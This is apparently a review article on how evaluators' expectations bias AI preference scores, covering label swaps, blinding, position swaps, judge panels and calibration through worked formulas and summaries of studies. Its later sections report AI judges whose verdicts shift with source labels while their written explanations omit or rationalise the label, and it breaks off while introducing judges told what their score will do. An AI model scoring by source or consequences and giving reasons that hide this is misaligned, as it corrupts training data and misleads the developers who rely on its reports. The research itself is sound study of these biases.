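# Blinding, label swaps, judge panels and calibration: removing evaluators' expectations from AI preference scores

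## How an evaluator's expectations enter a preference score

A preference score is an evaluator's judgment of how good an AI model's output is, and developers use such scores to train other models. The evaluator is either a human rater or an AI judge, which is a language model prompted or trained to score and compare outputs. The score is supposed to depend only on the output, but it also depends on what the evaluator expected before reading it. Sun, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Label Effects* that people and AI judges both trusted the same health answer more when it was presented as human-written than when it was presented as AI-generated. The prior effect is the part of a score that such an expectation causes.

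### From two responses to a reward

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, the standard way to train language models on preferences, has three steps (Lambert, 2025, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. Second, they have the model write two responses to a prompt, such as a request to explain compound interest, and an evaluator records which is better, often on a five-point scale with a tie in the middle. They use many such choices to fit a reward model, a network that takes in a prompt and a response and returns a single number. Third, they train the language model to write responses that get high numbers.

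The evaluator never sees most of the responses that this last step rewards. The reward model scores them all using the patterns it learned from the evaluator's choices, including any that came from the evaluator's expectations.

AI judges now supply many of these choices, mainly because they are cheap. Lambert estimates that one human preference costs a dollar or more and an AI preference less than a cent. As a rule of thumb, he says, human data has high noise and low bias, while AI data has low noise and high bias. Pan, Liang and Lin (2026) name two of these biases in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*: self-preference, where an AI judge scores its own output higher than an equally good output by another author, and position bias, a preference for whichever response is in a given slot. The distinction between noise and bias is the right starting point, but the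 rule of thumb probably understates human bias, since the human raters' scores in the health study also changed with the label.

### The additive model

A score can be written as a sum:

observed score = quality + label effect + position effect + noise

Quality is the score a response would get on its content alone. A source label is any statement, true or false, shown to the evaluator about who or what produced the response. The label effect is the change in score when only that label changes. The position effect is the change in a response's score due to its position. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) reports position bias even in judges that score a single response against a rubric, because the rubric's options also appear in some order. Noise is the variation between repeated ratings when nothing else has changed.

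Suppose a response has a quality of 7 on a ten-point scale, a label effect of 0.4, a position effect of 0.2, and noise with a standard deviation of 1. A single rating will typically land within a point of 7.6. Noise is as likely to raise a rating as lower it, so in an average of n independent ratings its standard deviation is divided by the square root of n, falling to 0.1 after a hundred ratings and 0.01 after ten thousand. The label and position effects are the same in every rating, so averaging doesn't reduce them. With more ratings, the average therefore approaches 7.6 rather than the response's quality of 7.

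Both kinds of error are large in practice. When two AI judges scored the same responses 50 times over, *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) attributed 44.7% of the variance in single scores to the judges' own randomness, which repetition can cure. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, compared that kind of randomness with the disagreement between three different judges and found the disagreement two to four times larger. Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues (2026), in *CyclicJudge*, derive what this does to a benchmark score built from n prompts, m responses to each prompt and K judges:

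variance of the score = prompt variance / n + response variance / (n × m) + residual variance / (n × m × K) + judge term

The judge term doesn't depend on n or m, so only adding judges reduces it. With 80 prompts, one response per prompt and one judge, it made up more than 94% of the variance.

Those offsets are differences in general severity, which the four-part sum leaves out. A harsh judge lowers both responses in a pair equally, so severity cancels in a comparison but not in absolute ratings. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) found that AI judges of student essays differed in severity by up to 219 points on a scale of 0 to 1000. A label effect also shifts absolute ratings, but it favours one response over the other, so it remains in comparisons too.

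The sum has two weaknesses. One is that nobody observes quality directly, so a score of 7.6 fits a quality of 7 with a bias of 0.6 just as well as a quality of 7.6 with no bias. *Play Favorites* (Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues, 2025) addresses this for self-preference by using reference scores from human experts. It fits each AI judge's score as a multiple of the reference score, plus a bonus if the judge wrote the response. In the paper's illustration, the multiple is 0.8 and the bonus is 0.25, so if two responses both have a reference score of 0.5, the judge gives its own 0.65 and the other 0.40. Without the reference scores, that gap of 0.25 could equally mean that the judge writes better.

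The other weakness is that a label effect can vary from one output to another. Loi (2026), in *Epistemic Constitutionalism*, reports a preregistered test in which OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol rated the strength of fixed arguments from 0 to 1. A national-security argument received 0.359 under the name of the anti-war group CODEPINK and 0.639 under that of the College Republicans. A civil-rights argument received 0.742 and 0.721 under the same two names. A fixed bonus for one organisation cannot produce both gaps. The label effect in the sum is therefore best read as an average over many outputs, which may be wrong for any one of them.

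### From scores to choices

Most preference data consists of choices, so something has to connect a choice to a score. The usual link is the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance of preferring response A to response B is the logistic function of the gap between their scores:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

A score gap of 0 gives a 50% chance of winning, a gap of 1 gives 73% and a gap of 2 gives 88%. Adding the same constant to both scores doesn't change the probability, because only the gap matters. Noise no longer appears as a separate term because the probability already accounts for it. For example, a response that scores 1 point higher still loses 27% of the time.

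If two responses are equally good, positions are balanced, and the evaluator's expectations add 0.4 to one response's score, the probability that the favoured source wins is 1 / (1 + e^−0.4) ≈ 0.60. It therefore wins about 60% of comparisons that should be even. In 100 comparisons it wins about 60, give or take 5, which chance could nearly explain. In 10,000 it wins about 6,000, give or take 50, so the data firmly supports a difference in quality that does not exist.

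Developers fit the reward model by choosing the scores that make the recorded choices most probable. For a 60–40 split, the best-fitting gap between the two scores is the natural logarithm of 60/40, or about 0.405. The reward model therefore learns the label effect as a difference in reward if something in the text lets it distinguish the two sources.

Expectations change the result most when the responses are close in quality. The same 0.4 bias moves the result by ten percentage points when the responses are equally good. If the unfavoured response is better by 0.2, the favoured one still wins 55% of the time, so the majority verdict is wrong. If the unfavoured response is better by 3, the bias only lowers its win rate from 95% to 93%.

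### When the source is evidence

Considering who made a claim is often sensible. Loi distinguishes verification, where readers can inspect the claim itself, as with a proof, from testimony, where they can't. The author's name adds nothing to verification, but a speaker's expertise, interests and expected position all bear on whether to believe testimony. Loi argues that a blanket rule of ignoring these factors discards evidence.

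A track record can even have a formula. *SkillCorpus* (2026), a collection of skills for AI agents, rates each contributing source by a weighted average:

track record = (n × the source's mean quality + 10 × the overall mean) / (n + 10)

Here n is the number of skills from that source, and the overall mean is 0.685 on a scale of 0 to 1. The fewer skills a source has, the closer its estimate stays to the overall mean. A source with ten skills averaging 0.885 gets an estimate of 0.785, halfway between its own mean and the overall mean. With ninety skills at the same average, it gets 0.865.

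An evaluator who is unsure of a response can use such a record in the same way, for example by giving a weight of 0.8 to their own reading of the content and 0.2 to the source's usual standard. If two sources usually differ by 2 points, equally good responses from them will then get scores 0.4 points apart. This gap is the label effect in the worked example, and it arises even though the evaluator acted reasonably.

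Counting a source's track record is still an error in a score meant to reward content. The weighted estimate is the most accurate on average across everything the two sources produce, but it marks down the weaker source's unusually good work and marks up the stronger source's lapses. A model in training has the most to learn from those cases. Averaging across evaluators adds to the problem by giving the track record too much weight. If twenty evaluators share the expectation, their average still carries the full gap of 0.4, because each has counted the same record. If twenty independent readings of the content were pooled first and the record applied once, the record would get a weight of about 1% and the gap would be about 0.025. Anyone who wants to include the track record can add it after the content is scored.

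An evaluator's score may also reflect how plausible the attribution is, rather than how good the argument is. In an earlier exploratory audit by Loi, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 scored an argument for keeping Germany's constitutional limit on public debt at 0.65 when no author was named and 0.60 when it was attributed to a leader of the Social Democrats. It gave the lower score on the ground that the position did not fit the party's usual stance. That may be a fair reason to doubt the attribution, but not to think the argument is weaker.

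When content is hard to check, it is harder to tell whether a judge is using evidence or making an error. *Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026) examines this problem for remarks attached to an unchanged answer, such as a note that "87% of reviewers found this unhelpful". If competent human raters also marked the answer down, the judge's lower score might be a rational use of evidence. The paper tested four kinds of remark on human raters and concluded that the results supported calling the judges' reaction a bias. Human raters are an imperfect standard, though, because labels affect their scores too. The question is easier for training scores, which should not depend on a remark that is not part of the response.

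### Where expectations come from, and which methods reach them

The most obvious cue is a declared source. It may describe the type of author or name a well-known model instead of using an anonymous identifier. In *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026), the word "expert" moved GPT-4o's verdicts more than the word "human", and *BiasScope* (2026) lists the use of well-known model names as a separate bias. Even without a label, length, formatting and turns of phrase may reveal the author. Stated consequences can also influence the score. For example, an instruction might mention that a low score will lead to a model's withdrawal, although this gives the evaluator no information about the response.

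Earlier scores can also affect a judge's scoring. *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) grew out of the observation that adding one example of a four-point answer to a judge's instructions shifted its scores for other, unrelated answers. Seeing the question can have an effect too. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026), an AI judge wrongly flagged 20% of correct answers when it saw only the answer, 54% when it also saw the question, and 15% when the relevant reference material was supplied. The question apparently prompted the judge to form its own view of the right answer and mark the given answer against that.

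Strictly, the label effect includes only the effect of the declared source. Expectations from style or from the judge's own guess have no term in the sum, so an analyst who looks only at labels will mistake their effect for quality.

The methods address different terms of the score. A label swap scores the same output under different source labels, which holds quality fixed and so isolates the label effect. Blinding aims to prevent that effect by hiding the source, and other cues to it, from the evaluator. A position swap addresses the position effect by having the evaluator judge the same pair twice, with the order reversed the second time. In the notation of *The Format is the Filter* (Gondara, Novikova and colleagues, 2026), the two verdicts are q + b and −q + b, so half their difference gives the preference q and half their sum gives the position bias b. A panel combines the verdicts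 of several judges, which averages out noise and the parts of the label and position effects that differ between judges, but not the parts they share. Calibration addresses the quality term by measuring a judge's errors on answers whose correctness developers can establish without the judge, for instance by running tests, and correcting the judge's other scores accordingly.

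## Testing for label effects by changing only the label

The simplest label swaps need only a subtraction, but the choice of labels and of comparison groups determines what the result means.

### The three-arm design

In *The Human-Authorship Halo*, Haverals and Martin (2026) ran a label swap on literary style. They took 30 passages from Barbara Wright's English translation of Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, a 1947 book that retells one trivial incident on a bus in 99 styles. They then had GPT-4 write a rival version of each passage from a short instruction, such as to retell the story in a Cockney dialect. Evaluators read the two versions side by side and chose the better match for the style.

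The experiment had three groups, or arms. Evaluators in the blind arm saw only "Version A" and "Version B". Those in the true arm saw one text correctly labeled as Queneau's and the other as GPT-4's, and those in the reversed arm saw these labels swapped. Each of the 556 human participants was in only one arm, because anyone who saw more than one might have noticed the manipulation. Thirteen AI judges did the same task, with three runs of every comparison.

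| Share choosing the AI text | No label | True labels | Reversed labels | Reversed minus true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 556 people | 55.3% | 47.8% | 61.5% | 13.7 points |
| 13 AI judges | 49.4% | 29.8% | 64.1% | 34.3 points |

The last column is the label effect:

label effect = share choosing the AI text under reversed labels − share choosing it under true labels

The blind arm isn't used in this subtraction, but it shows how much of the effect comes from each set of labels. Among people, true labels lowered the AI text's score by 7.5 points relative to the blind arm, and reversed labels raised it by 6.2. Among AI judges, the figures were 19.6 and 14.7.

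Both labels in a pair change at once. When the AI text gains the human label, Queneau's text gains the AI label, so the subtraction counts the advantage of the human label twice. The Bradley–Terry model separates it out. Let q be the AI text's lead in quality and b the advantage of carrying the human label. The log-odds of choosing the AI text (the logarithm of the share choosing it divided by the share not choosing it) are then q − b under true labels and q + b under reversed labels. Half the difference between them is b:

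b = ½ × (log-odds under reversed labels − log-odds under true labels)

For people, the log-odds are −0.09 and 0.47, so b is 0.28. For AI judges they are −0.86 and 0.58, so b is 0.72. If two texts were equally good, people would choose the one with the human label about 57% of the time, and AI judges would choose it about 67% of the time.

The blind arm tests this model. Half the sum of the two log-odds, q, predicts how often evaluators should choose the AI text when they see no labels. For people, the prediction is 54.7%, close to the observed 55.3%. For AI judges, it is 46.5%, against an observed 49.4%. This gap may mean that the AI label hurt slightly more than the human label helped, but it is also about as large as chance could produce.

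The main result is very unlikely to be due to chance. With 925 human choices in each arm, the difference of 13.7 points has a standard error of about 2.3 points. The AI judges made over 1,160 choices per arm, but these include three runs of each comparison, so they provide less information than the same number of independent choices would.

All 13 AI judges favoured the human label, and all by more than people did on average. Haverals and Martin compare them by Cohen's h, a measure of the distance between two proportions:

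h = 2 × arcsin(√p₁) − 2 × arcsin(√p₂)

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares of evaluators who chose the AI text under reversed and true labels, respectively. The value for people was 0.28. For AI judges, it ranged from 0.40 for Meta's Llama 4 Maverick to 1.50 for OpenAI's much older GPT-3.5 Turbo. The effect depended heavily on the text. In the Cockney exercise, AI judges chose GPT-4's version 9 times out of 39 under true labels and 35 out of 39 under reversed ones, while the share of people choosing it changed by only 11.6 percentage points. In a few other styles, labeling the AI text as human made evaluators less likely to choose it.

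### Other authors and other wordings

GPT-4 wrote every AI text in that experiment, so the result might have applied only to its writing. In a second study, Haverals and Martin had 14 models each write all 30 styles and then judge all the models' versions against Queneau's, giving 196 combinations of judge and writer. The judges chose the AI text 54.5% of the time without labels, 39.9% with true labels and 65.7% with reversed labels. The label effect, the difference between the last two figures, was 25.8 percentage points (95% confidence interval 24.1 to 27.6). It stayed between 23.6 and 27.1 points when any one model was left out, as judge or as writer. Single combinations ranged from −6.7 to +70 points, so the average does not reliably predict how a particular judge will treat a particular model's work.

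An AI judge keeps no memory between calls, so the same judge could evaluate the same pair in every arm. This makes it possible to count individual reversals as well as compare averages. Swapping the labels changed the judge's choice in 32.5% of 5,846 cases. The net shift towards the human label was 25.8 points, so about 29% of cases must have moved towards that label and about 3% away from it. When the choice changed, the written reasons usually changed to support the new choice.

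The wording of the labels could also explain the gap. "Human-written, by Queneau (transl. Wright)" names a celebrated author and "AI-generated, written by GPT-4" names a product, so the gap could reflect literary prestige as much as the difference between a person and a machine. Haverals and Martin repeated the AI part of the first study with two other pairs of labels.

| Labels | No label | True | Reversed | Label effect |
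|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queneau / GPT-4 | 49.4% | 29.8% | 64.1% | 34.3 points |
| "Human-authored" / "AI-authored" | 49.7% | 39.6% | 62.7% | 23.1 points |
| "written by a human" / "written by an award-winning AI" | 49.5% | 41.0% | 60.6% | 19.6 points |

The neutral labels produced an effect a third smaller than the original ones, so the paper is too generous in calling the effects comparable in size. Roughly 11 of the 34 points probably came from the names and the wording. The rest appears to come from the categories themselves, since most of it remained even with an award for the AI. With sampling turned off, neutral labels still gave 23.8 points, so randomness in the judges' answers wasn't the cause.

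The human judges saw only the original labels, so nobody knows how far their 13.7-point bias would have fallen with neutral ones. The claim that AI judges are 2.5 times as biased as people holds for one set of labels and for models available by mid-2025.

### Crossing the true source with the label

When evaluators rate one response at a time, researchers can cross the response's true source with the source shown. This two-by-two design has four cells, and each text appears under both labels. Three quantities come out of it:

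- label effect = the average, over both true sources, of the score under one label minus the score under the other
- source effect = the average, over both labels, of the score for one true source minus the score for the other
- interaction = the label effect for one true source minus the label effect for the other

The interaction is zero if a label adds the same amount whoever wrote the text.

The health study by Sun and colleagues used this design. Forty people each read 12 answers to health questions and rated their trust in them on a five-point scale. No one saw the same answer under both labels. These were the mean ratings:

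| True source | Human label | AI label | Label effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human professionals | 3.67 | 3.56 | 0.11 |
| GPT-4o | 3.92 | 3.78 | 0.14 |

Labelling an answer as AI lowered trust by 0.125 on average. The source effect was larger, at 0.235 in favour of GPT-4o's answers, and the interaction was only 0.03. A study that used only correct labels would have compared 3.78 with 3.67 and found a lead of 0.11 for the AI, because the label effect cancelled about half of the source effect.

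Eight AI judges showed the same pattern. Each gave higher ratings under the human label, significantly so in most cases, and each rated GPT-4o's answers above the professionals' under either label. Experts had checked that the two sets of answers were comparable in length, format and relevance, but GPT-4o's may still have been better, so their higher ratings can't be read as a bias.

Sun and colleagues also looked for traces of the label inside six open-weight models, whose internal calculations are open to inspection. Language models assign each piece of the input a weight, called attention, when they compute their next word. The researchers divided the attention on the label, and on the answer, by the number of tokens (word fragments) in each, and took the logarithm of the ratio:

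relative attention = log(attention per label token / attention per answer token)

The value was above zero in every model, so a token in the label received more weight than a token in the answer. It was also higher for the human label than for the AI label. Eye-tracking showed a similar difference in people, who looked more at the label when it named a human and more at the answer when it named an AI.

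Attention to a label evidently doesn't measure how much the label changes a score, and Sun and colleagues warn that it doesn't establish that the label causes the change. When they replaced the label with the meaningless "[TAG]" as a control, it often drew the most attention, yet the ratings stayed closer to those under the human label than to those under the AI label. These ratings suggest that the word "AI" lowers trust more than the word "human" raises it.

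### Matching quality before changing the label

The source effect in the health study may have combined bias with a real difference in quality between the two sets of answers. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) removed most of that ambiguity in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*. They studied a different pair of labels, "your own" and "another language model", and wanted to give judges nothing that carried a model's writing style.

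The ten models therefore chose constraints for a story instead of writing one. Each model picked 20 items from a fixed list of 200 one-sentence constraints on events, characters, setting and style, and did so 30 times. Each item's wording was the same whichever model chose it. All ten models then rated all 300 selections, without labels, on seven-point scales for originality, coherence, tellability (whether the story has a point worth telling) and dimensionality (whether the constraints depend on one another).

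These unlabelled scores supplied the matched pairs. A judge's own selection could be paired with another model's if that judge had scored them within 0.25 of each other on average and within one point on every scale. Each judge received 40 such pairs and rated each selection under both labels, three times per label, which came to 4,800 evaluations. The prompt named no models, so reputation couldn't enter. The mean scores were:

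| True source | "Your own selection" | "Another language model" |
|---|---|---|
| The judge | 4.92 | 4.50 |
| Another model | 4.91 | 4.48 |

Chae and colleagues analysed the scores with a regression:

score = β₀ + βL × label + βA × source + βLA × (label × source) + judge term + selection term + noise

The label variable distinguishes "your own" from "another language model", and the source variable records who actually made the selection. The judge and selection terms account for differences in judges' severity and differences between selections, so that neither is mistaken for an effect of the label. The estimates were +0.43 for the label, +0.02 for the source and −0.01 for the interaction. The same numbers can be calculated from the table by coding label and source as 1 for the judge's own and 0 otherwise. The label estimate is 4.91 − 4.48 = 0.43, the source estimate is 4.50 − 4.48 = 0.02,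 and the interaction is the difference between the two label effects, 0.42 − 0.43 = −0.01.

The researchers deliberately chose pairs that the judge rated about equally, so the near-zero source effect confirms that the matching worked. It doesn't show whether judges usually favour their own work. Matching on noisy scores can fail. If a judge's own selections are better on average, the ones that tie with another model's may have tied through bad luck, and their scores would differ again in a new round of ratings. That didn't happen here to any noticeable degree.

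The label raised scores on all four scales, by 0.57 for dimensionality, 0.53 for originality, 0.32 for tellability and 0.29 for coherence. Two judges, Llama 4 Maverick and Mistral Large 3, put at least 81% of their scores on two adjacent points of each scale, so they barely distinguished between selections. Without them, the overall label effect rose slightly, to 0.47.

### Separating a bonus from a penalty

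A difference of 0.43 between two labels could come from a bonus for "your own", a penalty for "another language model", or both. The scores from the unlabelled round tell these apart:

- inflation = score under "your own" − unlabelled score
- deflation = score under "another language model" − unlabelled score

| Judge | "Your own" | "Another language model" | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | +0.13 | −0.52 | 0.65 |
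| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +0.30 | −0.34 | 0.64 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | +0.18 | −0.44 | 0.62 |
| Kimi K2.6 | +0.15 | −0.39 | 0.53 |
| Mistral Large 3 | +0.08 | −0.27 | 0.35 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | +0.44 | +0.10 | 0.34 |
| Grok 4.3 | +0.13 | −0.20 | 0.32 |
| GPT-5.5 | −0.02 | −0.34 | 0.32 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | +0.28 | −0.02 | 0.30 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | −0.19 | −0.38 | 0.19 |

Six of the ten judges raised scores under one label and lowered them under the other. Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave a bonus but no reliable penalty, while GPT-5.5 gave a penalty but no reliable bonus. Llama 4 Maverick lowered its scores under any label. Averaged over the ten judges, the bonus is 0.15 and the penalty 0.28, so the penalty for other models' work accounts for about two-thirds of the label effect.

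Without a baseline, a label swap would make GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 look alike, because their gaps are almost equal. Telling Claude Opus 4.7 that work is its own raises the score it gives, whereas telling GPT-5.5 the same thing changes almost nothing. If a developer labeled only the judge's own drafts, as happens when a model revises its own work, Claude Opus 4.7's score would be biased and GPT-5.5's would be nearly unbiased.

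The split between bonus and penalty is less reliable than the gap. The unlabelled scores came from an earlier round, and the researchers also used them to choose the pairs. Any drift between rounds, or any luck in the scores that helped a selection get chosen, shifts both columns by the same amount. That shift cancels out in the gap but not in the bonus or the penalty.

### The same label on research proposals

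Lists of story constraints are unusual to judge, so Chae and colleagues repeated the test on research proposals. The ten models each wrote three proposals on each of three topics, 90 in all. Another model, Claude Haiku 4.5, rewrote them in a common style. The judges then scored them from 1 to 10 without labels, and the researchers formed 85 pairs of proposals whose overall scores differed by at most 0.5.

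Labeling the same proposal as the judge's own raised its overall score by 0.196, its novelty score by 0.244 and its excitement score by 0.206. Its feasibility score fell by 0.116, and its expected effectiveness score didn't change reliably.

The overall effect is much smaller than in the first experiment. The increase of 0.196 is about 2% of the range of a 1-to-10 scale, while the first experiment's 0.43 is about 7% of the range of a 1-to-7 scale. The reversal for feasibility is tentative, because its p-value was 0.016 and a strict correction for testing five scales would require a value below 0.01. If the reversal is real, subtracting a fixed amount from every score with a given label would not correct the bias, because some criteria would need a subtraction and others an addition. Averaging over criteria would also understate the bias, because the shifts partly cancel.

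### Labels that carry a reputation

Real evaluations often name the model being judged. In *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations*, Saraf, Rezvani Boroujeni and colleagues (2025) had ChatGPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 write blog posts on ten titles, then judge all 30 posts under four conditions: no labels, true labels, and two rotations of false labels. In one rotation, Claude's posts were labeled ChatGPT, ChatGPT's were labeled Gemini, and Gemini's were labeled Claude. Across the three labeled conditions, each post appeared once under each name.

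Saraf and colleagues report shifts of up to 50 percentage points in how often a judge voted a post the best for its title. Claude, for example, chose its own posts 46.7% of the time without labels, 60% when they were labeled Claude, 54.15% when they were labeled ChatGPT and 18.48% when they were labeled Gemini. Ratings of coherence, informativeness and conciseness moved by at most 12 points on a scale of 0 to 100.

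Results like these could arise because each judge favours its own name, or because the judges all favour models with a good general reputation, in which case they should rank the names alike. The results fit reputation better, since the name Claude generally helped and the name Gemini generally hurt, even with Gemini as the judge. Gemini chose its own posts 45.3% of the time without labels, 11.32% under its own name and 51.35% under the name Claude. But both explanations predict that Claude will favour the name Claude, so the design can't separate them in that case. Chae and colleagues chose anonymous labels for this reason.

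The exact sizes of the shifts in vote share deserve little weight. A share near 50% from ten independent choices has a standard error of about 16 points, and collecting more votes on the same ten titles wouldn't enlarge the sample of titles. The three models' shares also have to add up to 100%, so a post could gain votes because its own label improved or because a rival's got worse. Ratings don't have to add up to a fixed total, so their smaller shifts are probably a better guide to how much a name changes the score of a single post.

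In a code-review experiment, three open-weight models, Qwen3.6-27B, Gemma 4 31B and gpt-oss-120b, reviewed correct and faulty versions of 63 short programs and decided whether to merge the code into a project or test it first. The experiment changed only the tag naming the AI that had submitted the code. When the instructions were in English, Qwen was most willing to merge code under Anthropic's model names and least willing under those of its own family. OpenAI's gpt-oss was most lenient towards OpenAI's names. The three judges' rankings showed no consistent agreement, which casts doubt on the idea that AI judges share one ranking of names.

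The experiment also included invented names, which have no reputation. With instructions in English, these raised Qwen's probability of merging by 0.08 compared with no tag, while the name Claude Opus 4.6 raised it by 0.19, so only about 0.11 of that increase can be due to the particular name. With instructions in Polish or Chinese, an invented name lowered the probability slightly. For gpt-oss, the tag "an external assistant" lowered the probability most, by 0.20. Comparing a label with no label therefore mixes the effect of the label's meaning with the effect of having any label at all, and an invented name is a better baseline for measuring the effect of meaning. The sample was small, and a person had checked only ten of the programs, so the figures are rough.

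### Labels that name a nationality

The same method works for labels that name human authors. In *Source framing triggers systematic bias in large language models*, Germani and Spitale (2025) had four models evaluate 4,800 statements on 24 social, political and public-health topics, producing 192,000 assessments. Their preprint, *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models* (2025), compares agreement with a statement when no source is named and when it is attributed to "a person from China".

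Agreement fell in all four models when the statement carried the Chinese attribution. The largest overall fall, 6.18%, was in DeepSeek Reasoner, which is itself a Chinese model, so loyalty to a model's country of origin doesn't explain the result. On politics and international relations the falls were:

| Judge | Fall in agreement | Statistically significant |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Reasoner | 24.43% | Yes |
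| Grok 2 | 14.22% | Yes |
| Mistral | 4.51% | No |
| o3-mini | 2.64% | Yes |

DeepSeek's fall on these topics was about four times its overall average, so mixing them with less sensitive topics in an audit would have made the problem look much milder. Mistral's fall was larger than o3-mini's but not significant, presumably because its answers varied more. A non-significant result in a label swap can therefore mean that the judge is noisy rather than fair. In the University of Zurich's announcement of the study, Spitale concludes that language models should assist human reasoning and never act as judges. That goes further than the data, which show that attribution changes judgments but not whether hiding it would be enough.

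### Which score is right

If swapping the label changes the score, at least one of the two scores is wrong as a measure of content, but the swap can't show which. If a proposal gets 6.0 under one label and 6.2 under another, its quality might be 6.0, 6.2 or something outside that range. Averaging the two scores removes the gap between labels, but the average can still be too high or too low.

One of Queneau's exercises, a lipogram, has a partly checkable answer because the text must avoid a chosen letter, in this case "e". Wright's translation never uses it, while GPT-4's version uses it nine times, so Wright's version follows the rule better. AI judges wrongly chose GPT-4's text 11 times out of 38 under true labels and 23 times out of 36 under reversed labels. Their bias against AI writing made them more accurate under true labels because the text labelled as AI was also the one that broke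 the rule. People made the error less often under reversed labels (6 times out of 33) than under true ones (12 out of 31). These are small counts from a single exercise, but they show that a label effect is different from an error rate, and that removing a label can reduce bias while making a judge less accurate on some outputs.

The size of a label effect also can't be used to infer how much bias remains without labels. Suppose a judge takes 0.4 points off any text it believes an AI wrote, and believes whatever label it sees. A label swap will correctly measure an effect of 0.4 points. If the labels are removed, the judge might guess from the style, putting an 80% chance on AI authorship for texts that an AI wrote and 20% for texts that a person wrote. If it scales the penalty to that probability, it takes off 0.32 points on average from AI texts and 0.08 from human ones. This leaves a gap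 of 0.24 points in the unlabelled scores that looks like a difference in quality.

A label swap can also underestimate how much a judge's belief about the author affects the score. A judge that recognises the style may disbelieve a false label and ignore it, so swapping the label changes the score little or not at all, even though the judge's belief still affects it. In the code-review experiment, the models could name the submitter afterwards 99.8% of the time, so they had read the tag, but they may not have believed it.

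For the same reason, an unlabelled baseline isn't necessarily free of expectations. Chae and colleagues came close to eliminating them by removing style altogether, and found no reliable overall self-preference in the unlabelled scores after adjusting for quality and severity. Even so, a simple classifier could identify which of the ten models had made a selection 50.7% of the time, about five times the rate of chance. The judges apparently made little use of this information about the source, but ordinary prose contains far more of it.

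## Cues that judges act on but do not mention

Judges that favour an answer because of its author rarely say so in their explanations. A label swap needs at least two judgments of every output, but reading the explanations is not a reliable substitute. In Haverals and Martin's literary experiment, when a judge's verdict changed, its written reasons usually changed to support the new verdict.

### How often judges mention the label

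Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah (2025), in *The Silent Judge*, compared the effect of labels on verdicts with what the judges wrote about them. They used 100 pairs of answers from ELI5, a collection of plain-language explanations from Reddit, and 100 pairs of stories from LitBench, a creative-writing benchmark. A sentence about the source of each text followed the pair, such as "Response 1 was written by a human author". GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash each chose the better text and gave a reason, then did so again with the labels exchanged. Two rates summarise the results:

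- verdict shift rate = share choosing the first text when it has label A and the other has label B − share choosing it when the labels are exchanged
- cue acknowledgment rate = explanations that mention the label / all explanations

The paper describes the first rate as the proportion of verdicts that flip, but calculates it as this net difference, so the true proportion may be higher.

GPT-4o chose the first ELI5 answer 62% of the time when it was labeled "expert" and the other "unknown", and 44% when the labels were swapped, a shift of 18 points. The shift was 7 points for "human" over "unknown", and 4 points each for "human" over "AI" and "AI" over "unknown". On the stories, the "human" label had an advantage over the "AI" label of 16 points with GPT-4o and 22 with Gemini. Neither judge mentioned a label in any of its explanations.

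Marioriyad and colleagues conclude that judges rank sources in the order expert, human, AI, unknown. The preference for human over AI has the best support. Nobody compared expert with human directly, so the only evidence for ranking expert above human is the difference between 18 points and 7, for one judge on one dataset. The preference for AI over unknown is 4 or 5 pairs in 100, which could be chance in any one test, but the preference appeared in all four tests.

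Marioriyad and colleagues also tested labels that dated a text to 1950 or 2025. *The Judge Who Never Admits* extended the source and date experiments to six judges and added labels for the author's age, gender, ethnicity and education. No judge mentioned the source in more than 2% of its explanations. Yet swapping the human and AI labels on the stories shifted verdicts by 7 points (Gemini 2.0 Flash) to 45 points (Gemma 3 27B).

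Even a perfectly candid judge would need to mention the label only where it decided the verdict. If swapping the labels flips 7 pairs out of 100, the label overrode the content in one of the two judgments of each of those pairs, so 7 of the 200 explanations, or 3.5%, should mention it. Qwen3-235B's verdicts on ELI5 shifted by 7 points, and 2% of its explanations mentioned the label, which is not far below 3.5%. Gemma's story verdicts shifted by 45 points, which implies a rate of at least 22.5%, but only 1.5% of its explanations mentioned the source.

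The other labels show that a judge can also mention something that has little effect. These are the results for Qwen3-235B:

| Label | Shift on ELI5 | Mentioned | Shift on stories | Mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human or AI | 7 points | 2% | 25 points | 0% |
| New or old text | 32 points | 57% | 29 points | 5% |
| Old or young author | 17 points | 0% | 20 points | 0% |
| Black or white author | −3 points | 46% | 5 points | 4% |

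An auditor reading Qwen's explanations on ELI5 would worry about ethnicity, which barely affected the verdicts, and miss age, which did affect them. The date had about the same effect on verdicts in both datasets, but it appeared often in Qwen's explanations on one and rarely on the other.

The format of these experiments may partly explain why the judges did not mention the cues. They had to give their verdict before their reason, and the ELI5 instructions told them to consider correctness and clarity. Their explanations therefore show what they offer as an acceptable justification, which may have little to do with how they reached the verdict.

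An explanation can also follow the label while the verdict stays the same. To measure this, Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, take cases where a judge reaches the same verdict with false labels as with none. They convert both explanations into embeddings, lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning, and calculate:

explanation drift = (1 − cosine similarity of the two explanations) / 2

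Zero means the embeddings point in the same direction, and 1 means they point in opposite directions. Two explanations of the same verdict will differ somewhat even without labels, so the drift should be compared with the difference between two unlabelled runs. Tapwal and colleagues report substantial rationalisation towards the labels in judgments of summaries, but much less when the judge must write down evidence for each criterion, can no longer edit those notes, and then scores from them alone.

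### Telling the judge what its score will do

*Context Over Content* (Gupta, Nair and colleagues, 2026) tested whether judges change their verdicts when they know the consequences for the evaluated model. One of the three judges writes out its reasoning first, which avoids the problem of reasons written after the verdict.

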